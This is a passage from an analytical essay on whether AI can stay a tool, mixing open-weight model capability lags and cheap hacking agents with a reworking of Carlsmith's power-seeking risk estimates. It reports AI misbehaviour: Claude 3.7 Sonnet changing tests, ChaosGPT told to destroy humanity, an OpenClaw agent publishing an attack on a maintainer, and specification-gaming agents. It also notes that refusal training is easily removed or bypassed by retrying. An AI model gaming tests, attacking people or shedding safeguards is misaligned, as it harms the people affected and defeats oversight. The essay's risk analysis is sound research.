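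Other tests suggest a slightly longer lag. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, had similar overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. Developers may also have trained their models on problems like those in public tests, so the lag in ordinary use could be longer. On any of these estimates, a dissenter can probably already download a model close to last year's best.

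This lag depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. If every leading developer kept its weights private, including the Chinese companies behind many of the best open models, dissenters would have only the last published generation and any improvements they made themselves. They would always have those models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

Turning a downloaded model into an agent can take a programmer an afternoon, since free scaffolds exist. Running the agent is also cheap. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A full run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5,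 while DeepSeek's model did worse. At one run a day, the GLM-5.2 agent would cost about $17,000 a year, which many individuals could afford. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the agent would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

Further training can improve a model more than a scaffold can, but it costs more. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", which is the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. An individual might not be able to match this, because Z.ai has far more chips and expertise. Getting past a model's refusal to do harm takes much less. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and AISI itself got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional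 refusals by trying again.

### Agents with money and standing goals

At least one person has already tried to build an agent with a catastrophic goal, even if only as a stunt. In 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned the model into an agent and told it to "destroy humanity", dominate the world and become immortal. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to influence people, but it couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack computers or spread. We can't infer from this what today's models could do with the same instructions.

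Later projects have mostly had milder aims. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where it chose the stock and set the prices. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost. The same year, the nonprofit Sage started AI Village, in which agents built on several companies' models work in public on goals that take days or weeks. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000.

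OpenClaw, a free scaffold that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, lets individuals run something similar at home. It connects a model to its owner's files, email and messaging apps, and regularly prompts the model to check a list of standing instructions. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. He wrote on his blog that the agent then published an article attacking his character. Its owner was anonymous, so Shambaugh couldn't simply ask a company to switch it off.

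An agent like this could be volitional in the stricter sense, though its lasting goal is stored only in a text file. No agent in these projects clearly developed an aim that nobody had given it, and the damage was small. But the projects show that giving an agent a standing goal no longer takes a company, a research grant or much technical skill.

### Whether a world of tools could contain a rogue agent

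LeCun told Russell that if safeguards failed, people could build another AI system solely to stop the faulty one. He expected the specialized system to win if both had the same computing power, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler similarly argues that a world already using very capable AI services for security could withstand a superintelligent agent that came later.

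The majority would have far more resources. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times what MiniMax had spent on research computing in a year. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. A rogue project with 10,000 agents would be tiny by comparison. But most of the majority's chips would be busy with customers' work, and even a huge number of defensive agents would have to find the rogue agents before they could stop them.

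Defenders can also share what works. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, so open-weight models can help defenders too. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast.

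The at-least-one formula also favours attackers. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 99% chance of stopping an attack, ten will fail on average, and the chance that none fails is less than 1 in 20,000. How serious those failures are depends on how far the damage spreads. If ten hospitals lose their files, many patients may suffer, but the other 990 can learn from the attack and carry on. An engineered virus would need to escape only once. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it. LeCun's argument is therefore more persuasive for damage that people can contain and repair than for anything that copies itself.

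Published security fixes can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3 and the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers had published the code for security fixes before users received the updates, and the model used this code to develop working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Better AI could help defenders find many more weaknesses, but users would benefit only if they received the fixes before attackers could exploit those weaknesses.

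Human approval would slow defenders further. Suppose a rogue agent tries a new way into a network every five minutes, and a person takes 30 minutes to approve each countermeasure a defensive tool proposes. By the time the person has approved a response to one attempt, the agent has made six more. Adding more tools won't help if the same few people have to approve every countermeasure.

People can avoid some of this delay by approving certain responses in advance. Banks already let software block suspicious card payments, and a hospital could let a program disconnect any computer that seems to be infected. Such programs are autonomous but narrow, so the moderate version of a tool-only future allows them. They work best against attacks that somebody expected. Defenders facing a general agent that keeps inventing new methods might decide they need one of their own. A minority could therefore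 end the tool-only future even if its attacks failed, by leading the majority to build general agents too.

### How one dissenter could change the others' behaviour

A dissenter could have the same effect without attacking anyone if its agents won customers from developers that sold only tools. Whether those developers then built agents too would depend on how much competition each would tolerate.

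Suppose there are ten developers. Company A will build agents whatever its rivals do, B will build them once one rival has, C once two rivals have, and so on up to J, which needs nine. A's decision leads B to build, A and B together lead C to build, and eventually all ten are building agents. Now suppose B waits for two rivals instead of one. A still builds, but B and C both need two companies to go first, so nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of model in 1978 to explain why two crowds with almost the same members can behave very differently.

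In both versions, only one company wants to build agents regardless of what the others do. The versions differ only in B, which would have preferred to stay with tools. It may be impossible to stop every company from building agents, but governments and customers could still keep others from following by making it worthwhile for companies like B to wait.

### When a minority is enough

A single programmer with a scaffold can build an AI agent, and many have, which already rules out a future with no AI agents at all. The moderate version, which excludes only systems that are highly capable, general and highly autonomous, is harder to end because dissenters would need a model above whatever threshold counts as "highly capable". They could get one if a leading developer published its weights or failed to protect them, or if a company with a few hundred million dollars to spend joined them. At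 the lag Epoch AI measured, open-weight models would pass a threshold set at today's frontier within months. Computing limits could slow a dissenting company's training, but they wouldn't remove models that people have already downloaded.

If the damage stays local and other developers keep to tools, a few illegal agents, even highly capable ones, would be a problem for the police, much as computer viruses are now. AI would no longer be only a tool, but most of the benefits of a tool-only future could survive. A minority of builders would be enough to end those benefits if their agents could do irreversible harm before people responded, or if rivals and defenders built similar agents to keep up. The evidence on hacking makes faster attacks plausible, though AISI's tests without active defenders can't show that attackers would usually win.

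Much the same conditions apply to systems that are volitional in the stricter sense, because an owner can give an agent a lasting goal by writing a few lines of text. If the owner won't remove the goal, someone else has to find the computer the agent runs on.

Nobody has published a reliable way to build AI with aims that nobody gave it. If a builder wrote down the aim, the builder would have given it to the system. An enthusiast could let a model choose its own goals and then train it to keep them, but the result might be a model that merely writes about having goals. Downloading a stronger model wouldn't necessarily help. A small group of willing builders is therefore much less likely to be enough to produce such a system than to produce an autonomous one.

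Such aims could also appear by accident during training. In that case, N should count the training runs that produce autonomous systems, whatever their builders intended. If thirty independent runs each had a 1% chance of producing such aims, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did. Developers use similar methods, so the runs wouldn't be independent, and a method that was safe at one company might well be safe at the others. Running a million copies of one model would add far fewer chances than a million separate training runs. But if that model had acquired an aim of its own, most of the copies would probably share it.

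## How beliefs about developers' intentions change risk estimates

Someone who expects developers to stick to tools will usually consider AI less dangerous than someone who expects agents to be widespread. The size of the difference depends on what else has to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. One way to estimate it is to split the danger into steps, give each a probability, and then change only the probability that developers build agents.

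Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk. He estimated the chance that AI systems people have lost control of will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070, and he split that estimate into six parts.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which have three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is accurate enough for it to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. For example, it could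 predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people switching it off.

AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks the strategic awareness that an APS system needs. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not an APS system either, unless it chooses its words to advance an objective. But a system that can only answer questions could be one if it planned its answers to advance an objective. APS systems are therefore not quite the same as highly autonomous ones, and some could be sold as tools.

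| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
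| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the premises above it. For instance, 65% is the chance of high-impact failures if people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so, and find safe ones much harder to make.

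Carlsmith gives 80% mainly because planning and strategic awareness would help with much of the work people want done, such as running a business or a series of experiments. He has doubts partly because people have misjudged what a task requires before. It was unclear whether models like GPT-3 planned at all when they wrote code, though people might have expected complex coding to require planning. A collection of specialised systems might also do the work without forming an APS system together. He writes that if the premise is false, other kinds of AI are "basically the only game in town", so the remaining 20% is the closest his calculation comes to a probability for a tool-only future.

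He didn't treat these numbers as precise. His total varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, so the figures in the table show his 2021 view.

### Changing the incentives premise

The other five probabilities multiply to 0.0642. The total risk is that number times the probability of strong incentives.

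| Probability of strong incentives | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 80% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 95% | 6.1% |

Even complete certainty that developers have incentives to build capable planners would raise Carlsmith's total risk estimate to only 6.4%. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is good evidence that developers want such systems, but it adds about one percentage point for someone who otherwise agrees with Carlsmith. Evidence that developers didn't want them could lower the total by much more.

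The table makes low incentives look safer than they are, because it counts no risk at all from worlds where the premise is false. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone might build a dangerous system without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. A shorter version of his argument makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. It leaves out the incentives premise and puts alignment difficulty at 35% instead of 40%. If x is the probability of alignment difficulty when incentives are weak, then

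0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × x = 0.35,

so x is 15%. For someone who thinks strong incentives are only 20% likely, the average probability of alignment difficulty is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 20%. With the last three premises unchanged, the total is then 3.2%, compared with 5.6% when strong incentives are 80% likely. On this calculation, cutting the incentives premise by three quarters cuts the risk by less than half.

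The 15% is unreliable because it comes from rounded numbers. The last three premises would probably also be less likely if few people wanted APS systems. For someone who gives the incentives premise a 20% probability, the right risk estimate is probably between 1.3% and 3.2%.

### How reviewers and forecasters rated the premises

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's argument and gave their own probabilities. Eleven gave a separate probability for incentives, with a median of 80% and a range from 20% to 90%. Their estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

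Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, later rated the same premises in a project that Open Philanthropy funded. The table shows their median ratings from May 2023 beside the ratings of Carlsmith and four reviewers: AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, AI researcher Neel Nanda, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and philosopher David Thorstad.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Nanda | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
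|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 77% | 65% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 70% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 63% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 64% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Total, as stated | 5% | 65% | 9% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

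Disagreement about incentives explains very little of the spread in risk estimates. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, about 108 times Garfinkel's total. Their ratings of incentives account for a factor of only 1.1, compared with 5 for alignment difficulty and 3.2 for disempowerment. Nanda was much less sure than Garfinkel that strong incentives would exist, but his total was more than twenty times as high. Thorstad gave the lowest rating for incentives, 20%, but replacing it with Carlsmith's 80% would still leave his total below one in a million.

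The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, for a combined 42% compared with his 21%. They thought people would probably build these systems and have trouble making them safe. But they gave the last three premises a combined probability of 0.5%, compared with his 25%, because they doubted that the trouble would grow into a catastrophe. Part of this difference is ethical, because the last premise is about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently, and knowing more about AI companies wouldn't settle that.

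### Whether such systems would seek that much power

Carlsmith's reviewers differed most over the premises that rest on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the thesis's defenders have shown a much weaker claim than the one they need.

Even if power would help agents with many different goals, most of those agents might not pursue it. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. And most people who do pursue money or power stop far short of trying to rule the world. Thorstad therefore thinks the argument needs a third claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

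A misaligned AI system wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. One that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much, for example, would be harmless. A catastrophe would require a system that cared far too little about disempowering people, or that valued something else so much that getting enough of it would outweigh its concern about disempowering them.

Thorstad accepts that training often gives an AI the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He replies that these systems were simple and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving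 everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what a system would do under pressure to succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could presumably have explained why changing a test is cheating, but it sometimes changed tests anyway. Carlsmith's argument may also require a weaker claim than Thorstad's third. It requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale, and it counts their combined effect, so a few very badly misaligned systems might be enough, or many that each took a moderate amount of power.

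Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. In 2021, for example, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to reach valuable future states, and aimed to show that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that these theorems also don't establish the claim he thinks is necessary. An agent can keep its own options open without wanting to control everyone else's.

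Thorstad's paper is a good reason to lower the probability of alignment difficulty, though not to zero. It also mentions other ways to resist the argument, such as doubting that APS systems are feasible or that human disempowerment would be bad, but none of these involves denying the incentives. Replacing only Carlsmith's probability for incentives with Thorstad's 20% gives a total risk of 1.3%. Replacing only Carlsmith's probability for alignment difficulty with Thorstad's 0.1% gives 0.013%.

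### An incentive is not an intention

The incentives premise can be true whatever developers intend, so company plans alone can't settle it. Carlsmith counts it as an incentive if APS systems are useful, if building them is the most efficient way to get something else that people want, or if they are hard to avoid building. In his analogy, if the cheapest wood for tables burns easily, there are incentives to make flammable tables even if customers would prefer fireproof ones. Similarly, Microsoft could sincerely intend to limit its systems' autonomy and still have an incentive to train them as planners, if that were the easiest way to make them more useful.

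People can also have an incentive and not act on it. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back on after well-known accidents even though it was still useful.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the incentives will be strong, but sees a 40% chance that laws or caution will hold developers back anyway. The chance that developers respond to the incentives is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. They could replace Carlsmith's 80% with this figure, but they would also have to take the effects of law and caution out of his later premises, since he already expects regulation, liability and public anger to make some systems less attractive to deploy. If a new law would halve the risk, the total should fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. Someone who halved both the incentives premise and the high-impact failures premise because of that law would count its effect twice and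 get 1.3%.

### When danger changes what developers build

Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises without the condition that the earlier ones are true. This makes them easier to examine one at a time, but people can't then multiply their probabilities, because the premises aren't independent.

Suppose there is an even chance that the AI industry turns out to be careless or careful. A careless industry has a 90% chance of building dangerous systems and a 90% chance of ignoring early accidents. For a careful industry, the chances are 30% and 10%. On average, the industry has a 60% chance of building dangerous systems and a 50% chance of ignoring accidents, and multiplying these gives 30%. The correct answer is

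0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 42%.

Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because it doesn't account for the fact that an industry that has built dangerous systems is probably careless. A similar effect may explain why Kokotajlo's stated total of 65% was higher than the 44% he would get by multiplying. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was also about five times the product of their medians, although the product of medians taken from different people needn't match their overall estimate, even if everyone reasons well.

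Dependence can also lower the risk. If an AI system stole money or seized control of a power grid, companies might recall products and governments might ban some systems. A forecaster who assumes that developers in 2070 will face today's incentives, even after a series of such accidents, leaves out these responses. Carlsmith accounts for much of this effect in his premise about high-impact failures. He gives a 35% chance of avoiding such failures, and one of his main reasons is that he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. A reader who thinks warnings will work better than he does would raise that 35%. Cutting the total risk by a further third because accidents will make developers cautious would count the same warnings twice.

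OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack and its later restrictions on Astra provide some evidence of how developers respond to danger. So far, danger has affected which systems OpenAI works on, and for how long, more than whether it builds agents. A much more harmful accident could have a larger effect, particularly if governments responded to it.

### Counting accidental agents twice

A system could also become an agent without anyone intending it, for instance through training that rewards persistence. Carlsmith's 80% already includes this possibility, because his definition of incentives covers the chance that planning and strategic awareness emerge as by-products when developers make systems more sophisticated.

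Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that developers will build APS systems on purpose, and a one in three chance that such systems will appear by accident if they don't. The combined probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 80%. Adding another 10 percentage points for accidents would count them twice, bringing the probability to 90% and raising the total risk from 5.1% to 5.8%. The error is small here, but it would be larger if someone used Carlsmith's method to estimate a 5% risk from "agents that companies build" and then added a separate 5% for agents that emerge by accident.

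Unintended agency is also different from an unintended objective. A company may build a planner on purpose but give it the wrong goal by mistake, and that mistake belongs under alignment difficulty. If a forecaster raises their estimates for both the incentives premise and alignment difficulty because training can instil unwanted goals, they count the same mechanism twice.

### Wanting a tool-only future and expecting one

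A commenter on the Foresight Institute's announcement of its scenarios quoted a passage in which "nearly every expert interviewed" preferred a future in which AI remains a tool, at least for the near term. The same commenter ran a survey on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, in which banning AI agents got one vote out of 39. A survey on LessWrong also found little support for a ban.

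These results are compatible because the questions were so different. Foresight's experts considered a future in which powerful systems have limited agency. The survey asked about banning agents, a policy that takes the idea much further. Someone might prefer that people use tools and still oppose a law against a program that books flights. The commenter also noted that the survey question implied a permanent ban, and a member of Foresight's team agreed that people might have reacted differently to a tool future "locked in forever".

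The two groups also differed. Foresight lists 13 people who gave interviews or feedback on the tool scenario, including Saffron Huang of Anthropic, Rif A. Saurous of Google, and Aguirre, who campaigns for restrictions on AGI. All had agreed to help with a project about alternatives to AGI, so they may have been more sympathetic to such alternatives than most experts. The 39 votes came from readers of one forum. Neither group represents the people who decide what AI companies build.

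Neither result gives a probability. All 13 experts could prefer a tool-only future and still give it only a one in ten chance. In Carlsmith's calculation, a preference lowers the risk only if it changes what people do, for example by leading engineers to refuse certain work or voters to support a law.

Foresight's Metaculus questions are more useful for estimating risk because they are about what will happen, but each covers only one of the scenario's milestones. One milestone is for a country to set up a fund that owns shares in AI companies. A country could pay for that fund with profits from highly autonomous agents, so a high probability for this milestone would be little evidence that AI will remain a tool.

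### Autonomy in two sets of scenarios

Scenarios describe possible futures without necessarily giving their probabilities. They can still affect how people think about developers' choices, because their writers have to decide what autonomy depends on.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, ties the development of autonomous AI to technical progress. One of its two main variables is whether automated research leads quickly to fully autonomous general agents or progress slows and narrower systems take over. The other is whether one developer dominates. These variables produce five scenarios with two endings each.

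In its "Plateau" scenario, general agents keep losing track of long tasks, investors lose interest, and companies turn to cheap specialised products. In the happier of the two endings, people increasingly see AI as just another tool by 2029. This is close to the moderate version of a tool-only future, although accountants and programmers use specialised agents every day. It comes about mainly because more capable agents prove too hard to build, rather than because developers hold back. In Carlsmith's terms, the possibility premise has failed, at least for a while. The scenario also has progress levelling off by late 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Claude leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by August 2026.

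The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats autonomy as something people grant to AI. It rates each scenario on six uncertainties, with separate scales for capability and adoption, and the adoption scale includes how much autonomy people allow. At the bottom of that scale, people use AI regularly but restrict its autonomy considerably, and at the top they give it significant access and freedom to act.

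People could choose to restrain capable AI. In the "Augmented Growth" scenario, AI could do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks for social, legal and practical reasons, including a shortage of computing power. In "Transformation Economy", AI has similar abilities but does most tasks without human involvement. The difference between the two scenarios is roughly the difference that developers' and customers' choices could make.

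Even so, none of the five British scenarios is a tool-only world. "Augmented Growth" comes closest, but people stay in the loop only for most tasks, so highly autonomous agents could handle the rest. In "Slow Burn", where AI has the least autonomy, many office workers manage several agents and check on them occasionally. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be more widely adopted, and that high capability with low adoption is also possible. That combination could include a moderate kind of tool-only future, in which AI is very capable but people rarely let it act alone.

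The British scenarios also leave out any new UK government policy, because officials are meant to use them to test policies. The fact that none of them describes a tool-only world is therefore weak evidence that governments couldn't create one. Counting how many of the five contain autonomous AI wouldn't give a probability for the incentives premise either, since the authors chose the scenarios to be varied and explicitly gave no likelihoods.

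Some of the scenarios also describe people who approve decisions without making them. In CFG's "Take-off" scenario, AI systems run entire organisations by 2030, and the people nominally in charge approve what the systems recommend. A year earlier, people still sometimes overruled the systems, but most have since learned that the AI is nearly always right. A forecaster who asked only whether a person makes the final decision would classify the AI in these organisations as a tool. Carlsmith's calculation would depend more on whether the systems were planning towards their own objectives, and whether anyone could still tell.
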